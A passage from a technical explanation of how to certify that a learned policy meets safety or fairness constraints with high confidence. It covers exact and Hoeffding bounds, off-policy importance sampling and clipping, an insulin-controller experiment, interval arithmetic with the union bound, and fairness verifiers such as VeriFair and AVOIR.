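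In a simulator, the developer can simulate more children, but this does not work if the condition depends on what the policy does. For example, a constraint might limit the episode rate among runs in which the controller gives a large dose. A controller that rarely gives large doses produces few such runs, whichever patients the developer selects. If no run meets the condition, the only valid interval for the rate is 0 to 1.

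### Steps within a run are not independent

A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so one hundred day-long runs yield 28,800 readings. Because a low reading usually follows another low reading, these contain much less information than 28,800 independent samples would.

The exact binomial formula is exact only for independent outcomes. Suppose that blood sugar is low for eight hours, or 96 readings, in 5% of runs and never low in the others. The true share of low readings is then 5% of one third, or 1.67%. If the developer applies the formula to all 28,800 readings at 97.5% confidence, the upper bound falls below this true share whenever the sample contains four or fewer runs with low blood sugar, which happens in 44% of samples.

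The remedy is to compute one number per run, here the share of its readings that are low, and to use n = 100. Thomas and colleagues' insulin experiment also used one score per day. The betting intervals do not remove the problem, because the expected value of a reading depends on the readings before it.

Runs can also share a cause. If a simulator contains ten virtual patients and the developer runs each 200 times, the 2,000 runs may provide a good deal of information about those ten patients, but the sample size for a claim about patients in general is closer to ten.

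### Rare harms

When none of n runs is harmful, the exact upper bound on the harm rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α. At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so after 2,000 harmless runs the harm rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At the 97.5% level of the running example, the bound is about 3.7/n, or 0.18%.

Certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs, all harmless. A developer who plans for one harmful run needs about 47,000. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same limit would take about 150 million harmless runs. The t bound, by contrast, can pass a policy on too few runs. After two harmless runs, the sample standard deviation is zero, so the bound is zero and the policy passes any limit.

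The same uncertainty affects averages. If none of 2,000 day-long runs contains any low blood sugar, Gaffke's 97.5% upper bound on the average time with low blood sugar is still about 2.7 minutes a day, because blood sugar could be low for all 1,440 minutes of a rare run. If the developer can show that no run could have more than 144 minutes of low blood sugar, the bound falls to about 0.27 minutes a day.

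Simulating dangerous conditions more often than they would normally occur can reduce the number of runs needed. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, tested this in a small grid world where a trained agent had to reach a goal and avoid moving lava. The agent failed in about 0.4% of runs. Plain simulation took about 19,300 runs for the estimate of this failure rate to settle, while their method took about 550. The method learned to move the lava so that failures became more common, and weighted the outcomes to correct for the change.

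Xu and colleagues stopped when the estimate had changed little over the last 2,000 time steps, but this rule does not give a confidence bound. To get one, a developer would have to compute a confidence interval from the weighted outcomes. A failure that the altered simulator makes less likely has a weight above 1, so the weighted outcomes no longer lie between 0 and 1, and the developer needs to know the largest possible weight.

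## Bounding base variables for a policy that has not been run

Suppose the new insulin controller is too risky to try on a patient, and no simulator is good enough to test it on instead. The developer has only a log of the current controller's runs. The log gives p_cur directly, but not p_new, because the new controller would have chosen different doses, which would have changed the patient's blood sugar.

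A developer can usually test a new classifier on old data. A tumour is malignant or benign whichever classifier is used, for example, so the developer can run a new classifier on old scans and count its mistakes. A new controller can't be tested on old runs in this way because, as UMass Amherst points out, the choice of controller changes what data there would be. Estimating one policy's results from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. The policy that produced the data is the behavior policy, and the one to be certified is the evaluation policy. High-confidence off-policy evaluation adds a confidence bound to the estimate.

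### Weighting another policy's runs

The log is still useful if the current controller varies its doses at random. Suppose it makes one decision per run, choosing a small dose 80% of the time and a large dose 20% of the time. In 1,000 runs, 16 of the 800 small-dose runs and 20 of the 200 large-dose runs contain an episode, an overall rate of 3.6%. The new controller would choose each dose half the time, so it would give large doses 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often and small doses 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as often. Weighting each run by the ratio for its dose gives an estimated rate for the new controller of (20 × 2.5 + 16 × 0.625)/1,000, or 6%.

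This reweighting is called importance sampling. It extends to runs with many decisions. Let H be a trajectory, the record of the states s and actions a in one run of T steps. Its probability under a policy π is

Pr(H | π) = Pr(s1) π(a1 | s1) Pr(s2 | s1, a1) π(a2 | s2) ... π(aT | sT).

The policy determines only the π terms. The other terms describe the patient and are the same under both policies, so they cancel when we divide the trajectory's probability under the evaluation policy πe by its probability under the behavior policy πb. The weight is a product of action-probability ratios:

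w(H) = Pr(H | πe) / Pr(H | πb) = ∏ πe(at | st) / πb(at | st).

The developer therefore needs no model of the patient. Let h(H) be the number to be averaged, such as 1 for a run with an episode and 0 otherwise. The weighted average is unbiased because

E[w(H) h(H) | πb] = Σ Pr(H | πb) × [Pr(H | πe) / Pr(H | πb)] × h(H) = Σ Pr(H | πe) h(H) = E[h(H) | πe].

The middle step requires coverage, which means that in every state the evaluation policy can reach, the behavior policy must sometimes take each action the evaluation policy might take there. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that evaluating a given policy can therefore succeed on data too narrow for finding the best one. A controller that always gives the same dose for the same readings does not provide coverage for any policy that would give a different dose.

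Without coverage, the estimate is too low. If the current controller never gave large doses, the log would contain only the small-dose harm, and the estimate for the new controller would be 0.5 × 2% = 1% instead of 6%. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) points out that its lower bound on a policy's performance remains valid without coverage, because missing trajectories can only reduce an average of nonnegative scores. The same reduction makes an upper bound on harm invalid.

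The developer must also know the probability with which the behavior policy chose each action. Software can log these probabilities, but if doctors chose the doses, the developer has to estimate the probabilities, and the doctors may have responded to something that the log leaves out.

### What long trajectories cost

Suppose the behavior policy tosses a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the evaluation policy takes the first action with probability 0.75. Each ratio is 1.5 or 0.5. A trajectory with the first action at every step has the largest weight, 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. If the score h lies between 0 and 1, the weighted score lies between 0 and 3,325, and Hoeffding's inequality needs

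n = 3,325² × ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.7 billion

trajectories for a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05. With runs of the evaluation policy itself, it would need 150.

Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number of trajectories needed because it allows for weights that almost never occur. The average squared weight is 1.25²⁰, or about 87, so the bell-curve formula would require at most about 23,000 trajectories. But only 13% of the trajectories have a weight above 1, and they carry 90% of the total weight. The bell-curve formula is unreliable on data this skewed.

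The largest weight grows exponentially with the number of steps and is about 11 million at 40 steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that this exponential growth occurs even with data from a uniformly random policy, which would seem ideal for evaluating any other policy. With two actions and 20 steps, about one random trajectory in a million matches a deterministic policy at every step. A log of 2,000 trajectories almost certainly contains no match, and the estimated harm rate is then zero even if the policy is harmful.

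### Clipping

Thomas and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2015 with mountain car, a standard test task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They collected 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps, with scores between 0 and 1. The weighted scores averaged 0.191 and reached about 316, but the largest possible weighted score was above a billion. The true mean cannot be negative, yet Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million, and Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound gave about −130,000.

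To narrow the range, Thomas and colleagues replaced every weighted score above a threshold c with c. This clipping can't raise the mean, so a lower bound on the clipped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. The range shrinks to c, and the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound becomes 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)). Lowering c makes this term smaller, but setting it too low reduces the mean too much. On the mountain car data the best threshold was around 100, which raised the lower bound to 0.154. The threshold must not depend on the trajectories used to compute the bound, so they chose it on one twentieth of the data and computed the bound from the rest. Gaffke's lower bound, which requires only a known lower limit on the scores, would apply to independent weighted scores without clipping.

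*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes a 2024 method that smooths large ratios with a logarithm instead of cutting them off. The method's bounds remain valid when the developer uses them to select a policy.

Clipping is safe only for lower bounds. Clipping a weighted harm score lowers the estimate of harm, so a dangerous policy can pass. A developer who wants an upper bound on p_new can instead compute a lower bound on the probability of a run without an episode and subtract it from 1. This upper bound remains valid even when coverage is missing. In the example where the log has no large doses, the estimated probability of an episode-free run is 0.5 × 98% = 49%, so the harm rate could be as high as 51%, a bound too loose to be informative.

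The drawback is noise, because when harm is rare, nearly every run is free of episodes and contributes its full weight. In the coin-toss example, even if all 2,000 logged trajectories were harmless, the bell-curve formula would give an upper bound on harm of about 41%, compared with 0.18% from 2,000 harmless runs of the policy itself.

### Other ways to reduce the noise

Per-decision importance sampling weights the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. In the coin-toss example, a reward at step 5 has a weight of at most 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The estimate stays unbiased, but rewards at the last steps are still weighted by the full product of ratios. The method also works only if h is a sum of rewards over steps. An episode indicator meets this condition if the reward is 1 only at the step where the first episode begins. As with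 unweighted runs, each trajectory's total counts as one data point.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ wi h(Hi) / Σ wi.

The weighted importance sampling estimate always lies within the range of the observed scores and usually varies much less than the ordinary importance sampling estimate, but it is biased. With a log of one run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's own score, whatever policy the developer wants to evaluate. The bias disappears as the log grows. But the terms share a denominator, so they are not independent, and Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound don't apply. Developers often use the bootstrap instead, which gives only an approximate guarantee.

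A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that moves together with the estimate. Subtracting its deviation from that mean removes some of the noise. Doubly robust estimates build one from a model's predictions. For a single decision with outcome r, the estimate is

q̂(s, πe) + [πe(a | s) / πb(a | s)] × (r − q̂(s, a)),

where q̂(s, a) is the predicted outcome of action a and q̂(s, πe) is the average prediction over the evaluation policy's actions. If the ratios are right, errors in the model cancel out on average and the estimate is unbiased. If the model is right, the ratios may be wrong. The developer has to fit the model on separate data.

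How much a model helps depends on the quantity being estimated. The 2026 economics survey gives the lowest variance that such estimates can reach. In the two-dose example, a perfect model would reduce the episode indicator's variance per run only from 0.128 to 0.119, because it can predict the rate of episodes but not which runs contain one. For the indicator of an episode-free run, the variance would fall from 0.548 to the same 0.119. A good model can therefore remove most of the noise that comes with bounding harm in the safe direction.

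*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill) extends the doubly robust estimator and often reduces mean squared error by orders of magnitude compared with existing methods. A certificate also needs a confidence bound, which a small error on test problems does not provide.

Developers can also avoid weights by fitting a model of the environment to the log and running the new policy in it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposed two methods that bootstrap such models, and acknowledged that they need less data but give no strict guarantees. If the model cannot represent the real environment, its estimates have an error that more data will not remove and the bootstrap does not detect. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the approach to problems with few enough states to list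 in a table.

Other recent work uses different data or bounds a different quantity. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to compute intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic trajectories. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives finite-sample intervals for the outcome of an individual decision. These intervals suit a doctor predicting what may happen to the next patient, but a base variable is an average, so it needs an interval for the mean.

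### Several base variables from one log

The weight depends only on the actions, so the same weights work for every base variable. To estimate the average minutes of low blood sugar instead of the episode rate, the developer changes h and keeps w. For p_cur, every weight is 1. The developer can therefore estimate both base variables of the running example from the same 2,000 logged runs.

Conditions need some care. If the condition is fixed before the run starts, such as whether the patient is a child, the developer can simply select those runs. If it depends on the policy's actions, as with runs that include a large dose, the conditional average is a ratio of two weighted averages:

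E[h | c] = E[w h 1c] / E[w 1c],

where 1c is 1 if the run meets the condition and both averages on the right are over the behavior policy's runs. The developer can treat the numerator and the denominator as two base variables and leave the division to the combining function.

All these estimates depend on the same few heavily weighted runs, so they tend to be wrong together. The certificate is still valid, because the union bound holds however the errors are related.

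### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues arranged their insulin experiment so that the product of ratios disappears. The controller computes the dose before a meal as

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR.

The target is 108 mg/dL. CR is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how much one unit lowers blood sugar. Both differ from person to person. A doctor proposes a range for each, here 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and every day the software draws one pair at random from them. Each day therefore has one action, choosing the pair, and one ratio, however many meals follow.

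The algorithm searched for a better range of pairs rather than a single best pair. It considered 27 rectangles inside the doctor's range, each with a quarter of that range's area. Ordinary importance sampling would give a day a weight of 4 if its pair lay inside the rectangle and 0 otherwise. Thomas and colleagues used a variant that drops the days outside and rescales the rest, so that every remaining weight is 1. Apart from a control variate, each rectangle's estimate is then the average score of the days whose pairs fell inside it.

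The patient was a virtual adult in the type 1 diabetes metabolic simulator (T1DMS), which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests. The patient ate three meals a day of random size at random times. The constraint score gave each minute with blood sugar g below 108 a penalty of (g − 108)²/1623 and averaged the penalties over the day. The main objective added a penalty for high blood sugar at half that rate. The algorithm had to ensure, with δ = 0.05, that the average penalty for low blood sugar did not rise.

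The algorithm computed 28 Student's t bounds, one for each rectangle and one for the doctor's range, each with an error probability of 0.05/28. A rectangle passed if its worst plausible score was at least as good as the best plausible score of the doctor's range. It then returned the passing rectangle with the best estimate on the main objective.

In the 2019 paper, the algorithm first returned solutions after one month of data and did so in every trial after five months, which the paper also describes as roughly 180 days. The 2017 version reports that the algorithm returned some solutions after one month and almost always returned one after six. A version of the algorithm without the constraint needed about 75 days of data before fewer than 5% of its proposals made low blood sugar worse. In the 2019 paper, the constrained algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same point,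 so the guarantee required little extra data in this experiment.

The doctor's range did not guarantee safety, since values of CR near 8.5 caused frequent low blood sugar. Even so, there were no failures in 200 trials, which for any one amount of data puts the failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

The control variate came from a second simulated patient with a similar response to insulin. That patient's best settings often caused dangerously low blood sugar in the first patient, so the model was useless for choosing doses, yet it reduced the noise. Without the control variate, violations were more common but stayed well below 5%.

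Thomas and colleagues also tried other constraints, with 32 trials each. When the constraint counted only the time at or below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most minutes then scored zero. The original constraint had often led to more time with high blood sugar, so another version prohibited that increase. No rectangle could both meet this constraint and improve the main objective, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found every time. On all ten of the simulator's adults, violations stayed well below 5% under every constraint.

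These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that its statistical bounds are accurate. After one month, a rectangle contains only seven or eight days on average, and a t bound with an error probability of 0.18% is not guaranteed to be accurate on so few skewed scores. The method also requires the patient to use randomly chosen settings, some of them harmful, because a log of one fixed pair would contain no information about any other pair.

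The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* repeats the experiment with an open-source simulator and a different virtual patient. Each logged day includes a second reward that penalises only low blood sugar, and the suffix `[1]` in the constraint string `J_pi_new_US_[1] >= -5.4` selects this reward. The developers estimated the baseline of −5.4 from 5,000 simulated days and entered it as a constant, so the certificate does not account for any error in that estimate.

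When the algorithm could choose the size of the rectangle, it shrank the rectangle until it contained only a few days with good scores. Fixing the area at one third of the original range solved this. Over 100 trials at each amount of data, the algorithm never violated the constraint. It first returned solutions with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days to return one every time.

### Working with unfamiliar teammates

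Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, had to handle the long products of ratios that the insulin experiment avoided. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never trained with, such as warehouse robots from another manufacturer. If the teammates choose their actions independently of the agent's policy and do not change their behaviour after the data is collected, their action probabilities cancel from the weight, as the probabilities of the patient's responses do, leaving only the agent's ratios.

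Zorzi and colleagues used part of the log to estimate how the environment responds and which of several known types each teammate belongs to. They built a doubly robust estimate from this model and applied it to the rest of the log. A wrong guess about a teammate's type makes the estimate noisier but not biased, because the behavior policy's probabilities are known. They divided δ by the number of candidate policies and computed both clipped empirical Bernstein bounds and t bounds. The clipped bound does not allow negative scores, which doubly robust estimation can produce, so they added a constant to every score and subtracted it from the bound.

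| Task | Size | Constraint | δ | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 10 states, 3 agents, 200 steps | Enough agreement between agents | 0.15 | With t bounds, a solution in about 25% of trials from only 20 trajectories |
| Two-player blackjack | 8,192 state-action pairs | Enough agreement between players | 0.05 | Needed about 5,000 trajectories to start returning policies |
| Level-based foraging | Over 31,000 state-action pairs, 25 steps | High enough average reward | 0.05 | With t bounds, a solution in about 75% of trials from 10,000 trajectories |

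In Chain World, an algorithm that chose the policy with the best estimated reward violated the constraint in 10 to 25% of trials. The new method never violated it there, and did so in blackjack only when it used t bounds on very small logs. Per-decision importance sampling without a model rarely certified a policy in Chain World and never did in blackjack, so most of the gain came from the doubly robust estimate.

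The evidence for the 5% guarantee is thin. The foraging experiment had 10 trials for each of three behavior policies at each log size, and 30 trials without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. In blackjack and foraging, Zorzi and colleagues also limited the estimates to a range based on knowledge of the task, which can introduce bias if the range is too narrow. They set the clipping thresholds by hand, and the empirical Bernstein guarantee holds only if they chose them without looking at the trajectories used to compute the bound.

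## Combining the intervals into one bound on the constraint

Once each base variable has a confidence interval, the developer needs the largest value of g that the intervals allow. The developer finds it with interval arithmetic, working up the parse tree and computing a range for each operation's result from the ranges of its inputs. The upper end of the range at the top of the tree is the high-confidence upper bound on g.

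### A rule for each operation

Suppose v lies between a and b, and w lies between c and d.

| Operation | Smallest result | Largest result |
|---|---|---|
| v + w | a + c | b + d |
| v − w | a − d | b − c |
| v × w | smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd | largest of ac, ad, bc, bd |
| v / w, if c > 0 or d < 0 | smallest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d | largest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d |
| abs(v) | a if a ≥ 0, −b if b ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | larger of −a and b |
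| min(v, w) | smaller of a and c | smaller of b and d |
| max(v, w) | larger of a and c | larger of b and d |

Sums, minima and maxima never fall when an input rises, so the lowest inputs give the lowest result and the highest inputs give the highest. The difference v − w falls as w rises, so it is largest when v is at its upper bound b and w is at its lower bound c.

Products are harder to bound because the inputs can be negative. For any fixed w, the product vw is linear in v, so its extremes are at the endpoints of v's interval. The same is true of w for any fixed v. So the smallest and largest values of vw are among the four products of the endpoints. If v runs from −1 to 2 and w from −3 to 4, these products are 3, −4, −6 and 8, and vw ranges from −6 to 8.

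A quotient is v multiplied by 1/w. If the range of w excludes zero, 1/w lies between 1/d and 1/c, and the product rule applies. If the range includes zero, the quotient can be arbitrarily large, and Giguere sets its range to (−∞, ∞). This can easily happen when w is the rate of a rare event. After 2,000 runs with a sample rate of 3%, Hoeffding's 97.5% lower bound is just below zero, so dividing by that rate gives no bound, whereas the exact binomial lower bound is about 0.023, so the quotient's range is finite.

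The table in Giguere's dissertation has errors in three of these rules. In the notation above, it lists ab instead of ac for products and a/b instead of a/c for quotients. For absolute values, it gives the condition for an all-negative range as b ≥ 0 instead of b ≤ 0. With two positive rates, the quotient error can only make the range too wide. The product error is more serious because it can make the lower limit too high. If v runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and w from 0.1 to 0.2, the product can be as low as 0.08, but the printed rule gives a range from 0.09 to 0.72. A constraint that requires a minimum product could then pass when it should fail.

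The demographic parity constraint from the bank example allows men's and women's approval rates to differ by at most 0.15. Suppose the intervals for these rates are 0.50 to 0.58 for men and 0.47 to 0.55 for women. The difference lies between −0.05 and 0.11, so its absolute value lies between 0 and 0.11. Subtracting 0.15 gives a range for g of −0.15 to −0.04, so the model passes.

### Why the bound is valid

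The first step of the proof is deterministic. Suppose every base variable lies in its interval. A constant's range contains only that constant, so the true value of every leaf is in its range. Each rule returns a range that contains every result the operation can produce from inputs within their ranges. By induction from the leaves to the top of the tree, the true result of every operation is in its range, so g lies in the output range.

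The second step finds the probability that every base variable does lie in its interval. Let δ1, ..., δk be the error probabilities of the k intervals. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses its base variable is at most their sum. If U is the upper end of the output range, then

Pr(g(θ) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − (δ1 + ... + δk).

The developer chooses the error probabilities so that they add up to δ.

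Neither step assumes that the estimates are independent. Giguere writes that his interface assumes independent parameters, but this explains why the bounds can be loose, and they are valid without independence. The rules allow every combination of values within the intervals, including unlikely or impossible ones. The union bound likewise allows for the worst case, in which no two intervals miss their true values on the same data set.

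The union bound itself adds very little looseness. If a developer knew that the errors of two intervals were independent, each interval could have an error probability of 2.53% instead of 2.5%. Most of the looseness comes from allowing every base variable to be at its worst value at the same time.

The proof also works for several formulas at once. When all the intervals contain their base variables, every bound computed from them is correct. A developer can therefore test many constraints on the same intervals with a single δ, and can write a new constraint after seeing the intervals. The developer must fix the policy and the error probability of each interval beforehand.

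### Sharing the error probability

The simplest choice is to give each of the k base variables an error probability of δ/k. This is cheap, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the square root of a logarithm. At δ = 0.05, going from one base variable to ten multiplies each one-sided margin by

√(ln 200 / ln 20) ≈ 1.33,

so each margin grows by only about a third. With 100 base variables, it grows by 59%. The bigger cost is that the margins add up. If g is a sum of ten base variables, its margin is the total of ten margins, each a third wider than it would be alone.

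Some constraints need only one end of each interval. According to UMass Amherst, software can determine which ends are needed from the parse tree. It starts at the top of the tree, where only the upper end matters. The upper end of a sum depends on the upper ends of both inputs, while the upper end of a difference depends on the upper end of the first input and the lower end of the second. The upper end of an absolute value depends on both ends of its input. In the running example, computing two-sided intervals instead of the two one-sided bounds would leave 1.25% for each end and raise the Hoeffding bound on g from 0.043 to 0.048.

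Constants need no share of δ because they have no sampling error. *Variants*, the documentation of an open-source implementation of a Seldonian algorithm, describes a scheme that halves δ at every operation with two inputs. In the demographic parity tree, that scheme would give half of δ to the constant 0.15 and a quarter to each approval rate. Giving the constant no share doubles each rate's share to half of δ.

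A base variable that appears several times needs only one interval, because an interval that contains the variable's true value is correct at every appearance. In an example from *Variants*, a variable appears three times, with error probabilities of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8. The software can add these and compute a single interval with an error probability of 7δ/8.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VeriFair, a tool that checks whether a classifier meets a fairness requirement. VeriFair assigns a share of the allowed failure probability to each appearance of a variable and none to constants. The 80% rule uses both A/B and B/A, so it takes four shares, although two would be enough.

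Unequal shares of δ sometimes give a tighter bound than equal shares. *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) presents AVOIR, a tool that monitors a model's decisions and searches for the shares that let it decide soonest whether a requirement is met. In one of the paper's examples, δ is 0.1, one group has 1,550 observations and the other has 310, and the two margins must total at most 0.2. Equal shares give a total of 0.2004. Giving the smaller group 2.35 times the larger group's share reduces the total to 0.1996, which meets the limit. The paper states that the larger group should get the larger share, but its formula implies that the smaller group should.

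As this example suggests, the gains tend to be small. AVOIR reached a verdict in 2.5% fewer steps than with equal shares when Maneriker and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts students' ratings of professors. On census income data, it took 870 steps instead of 960. In the running example, where the samples are the same size and the margins are similar, the best shares would lower the bound on g by less than 0.0001.

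Choosing the shares after seeing the outcomes can undermine the guarantee. The union bound applies to shares fixed in advance, but AVOIR recalculates them as the data arrive. The proof by Maneriker and colleagues treats the final shares as fixed, so it does not fully establish the stated error probability. A developer with a fixed data set can avoid this problem by setting the shares from the sample sizes alone.

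### The running example fails

With the Hoeffding bounds on p_new and p_cur, the upper bound on g = p_new − 0.9 p_cur is

U = 0.0604 − 0.9 × 0.0196 ≈ +0.043.

With the exact binomial bounds,

U = 0.0384 − 0.9 × 0.0409 ≈ +0.002.

Both bounds are above zero, so both tests fail. The procedure returns No Solution Found, and the current controller stays in use. Even at the worst values that the exact bounds allow, the new controller's episode rate is about 6% lower than the current controller's, but the developer required a 10% reduction.

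The controller fails the exact test so narrowly that splitting δ incorrectly would change the result. If the developer gave each of the two bounds the full 5%, U would be about −0.001 and the controller would pass. The union bound would then guarantee only that the error probability is at most 10%, twice what the developer had accepted.

The correct test is much stricter than its 5% error limit requires. If the two sets of runs are independent and the new controller's true rate is just over 0.9 times the current one's, the new controller would pass only about 0.3% of the time, by a normal approximation. Passing would take a combination of luck in both samples that is much rarer than an error in either bound. Estimating g directly, instead of bounding its parts, removes much of this excess strictness.

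Adding the 4% cap on the new controller's rate requires no further interval. The cap's term, p_new − 0.04, is at most 0.0384 − 0.04 = −0.0016, so the developer can report that the new controller meets the cap, at the same 5% error probability. The larger of the two terms is still about +0.002 because the controller fails the comparison.

### Variables that appear more than once

Suppose a bank wants at least 27% of its approved applicants to repay. Let v be the fraction of all applicants whom the model approves and who repay, and let w be the fraction whom it approves and who do not. The share of approved applicants who repay is

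v/(v + w).

Suppose v lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and w between 0.4 and 0.5. Then v + w lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so the quotient rule puts v/(v + w) between 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the model fails. But the lower end uses v = 0.2 in the numerator and v = 0.3 in the denominator, and v cannot have both values at once.

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by v gives an equivalent formula in which each variable appears once:

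1/(1 + w/v).

Now w/v lies between 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the share lies between 0.286 and 0.429. The model passes with the same data, intervals and δ. Both ranges are valid, but the first includes values that the share cannot take.

Squares cause the same problem if the user writes them as products. If v lies between −0.1 and 0.2, the product rule gives a range of −0.02 to 0.04 for v × v, although a square cannot be negative. A separate rule for squares avoids this.

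The output range is exact if each base variable appears only once and no denominator's range includes zero, meaning that each end of the range comes from some combination of values within the intervals. This holds because the two inputs to an operation then share no variables, so both can be at their extremes together. The running example meets this condition, and so does equalised odds, which uses four different error rates once each.

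Some formulas with repeated variables still have an exact upper bound. In the capped version of the running example, p_new appears twice, but both terms are largest when p_new is at its upper bound. In the 80% rule, A and B each appear in both A/B and B/A, and the two ratios move in opposite directions. The upper bound on g is still exact because it depends only on how small the smaller ratio can be. This value is the lower of the two ratios' minimums, and each minimum can occur by itself. The lower end of the range for g can be too low, but the safety test does not use it.

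If no rewriting helps, the software can cut an interval into pieces, compute a range for each piece and combine the ranges. In the repayment example, cutting the interval for v in half narrows the original formula's range from 0.25–0.5 to 0.267–0.462. Ten pieces give 0.282–0.435. The cuts use no additional δ because the intervals stay the same. They do add computing time, since ten pieces for each of six variables make a million combinations.

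Even an exact range can be wider than necessary, because base variables with different names may be related. Giguere gives the example of E[f(Z)] + E[−f(Z)], which is always zero. If the intervals for the two terms are 0.4 to 0.6 and −0.6 to −0.4, the output range is −0.2 to 0.2. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more common case, in which two outcomes cannot happen together. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, but separate intervals may allow a larger total. A user who knows of such a relation can rewrite the formula or cap the range.

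### A test on resampled court records

Giguere tested whether his software's upper bounds are above the true g as often as they should be. He used 5,278 records that the news organisation ProPublica published in its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. He treated these records as the entire population so he could compute the true g exactly. He then trained a logistic regression model on all of them to predict reoffending.

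He drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 records each, with replacement. For each data set, he computed upper bounds at δ = 0.05 for demographic parity, disparate impact, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalised odds, comparing white and non-white offenders. The limit on differences was 0.1, and the minimum ratio for disparate impact was 0.8. Training the model on the whole population did not bias the test, because the model was fixed before he drew the data sets.

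For all five definitions, at least 95% of the upper bounds were above the true g with both Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t. The t bounds were always tighter. For equalised odds, both kinds of bound were loose, which Giguere attributed partly to the intervals themselves and partly to interval arithmetic.

The bounds were valid, but some were too wide to certify anything. With 1,000 records in two groups, the two Hoeffding margins for demographic parity total at least 0.13, whatever the group sizes, so even a model with identical approval rates in the sample could not have passed the 0.1 limit. Equalised odds divides the records among four error rates, and its margins total at least 0.40.

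Bounds this conservative could also pass this test even if the software had errors. For example, none of the five definitions multiplies two base variables, so the test could not have revealed an error like the one in the printed product rule.

### Fairness verifiers and monitors

VeriFair uses the same approach to check a finished classifier. It draws simulated people from a model of the population, runs the classifier on them, and keeps sampling until it can prove or disprove the requirement. Because the stopping point depends on the data, VeriFair uses wider intervals that remain valid whenever sampling stops. It may never stop if the classifier is exactly at the limit, such as a ratio of 0.8.

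VeriFair does not examine the classifier's internals, so the number of samples it needs does not depend on the classifier's size. Bastani and colleagues used it to check a neural network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with an error probability of 1 in 10 billion. The largest network in the test set of FairSquare, an earlier tool that computes the probabilities by numerical integration, had 37 parameters. Under Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the error probability from 5% to 1 in 10 billion takes only about eight times as many samples, for the same reason that sharing δ requires few extra samples. However, VeriFair's verdict applies to the simulated population, so it is only as good as the population model.

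VeriFair and AVOIR store each range as an estimate plus or minus a margin, which loses information when they divide one range by another. Suppose one group's false-positive rate is 0.4 ± 0.05 and another's is 0.2 ± 0.05. The quotient rule gives a range of 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 to 0.45/0.15 = 3 for their ratio. The estimated ratio is 2, so a symmetric range that reaches 3 must also reach down to 1. A tool using the symmetric range could not show that the ratio is above 1.1, even though the quotient rule gives a lower limit of 1.4.

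This probably explains a result Maneriker and colleagues got when they applied AVOIR to the COMPAS data. AVOIR could not show a violation when they required the false-positive rate for African-American defendants to be less than 1.1 times the rate for Caucasian defendants. When they inverted the ratio and required it to be above 0.9, which is almost the same requirement, AVOIR found a violation after 3,350 assessments, about half of those available. They attributed the difference to the low rate in the denominator, but with the quotient rule in the table above, the intervals that proved a violation of the second requirement would also have proved a violation of the first.

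*Interactive Fairness Auditing* (2025) adds a graphical interface to AVOIR that lets users choose a fairness measure, inspect violations on charts and revise the requirement.

Henzinger and colleagues built monitors that track a single long sequence of decisions and update their bounds after each one. The monitors for general formulas also use interval arithmetic and the union bound. Repeated checking requires wider intervals. Henzinger and colleagues show that an ordinary Hoeffding interval, recomputed after every toss of a fair coin, will eventually miss the true value with probability 1. They therefore also provide monitors whose intervals are valid at all times simultaneously.

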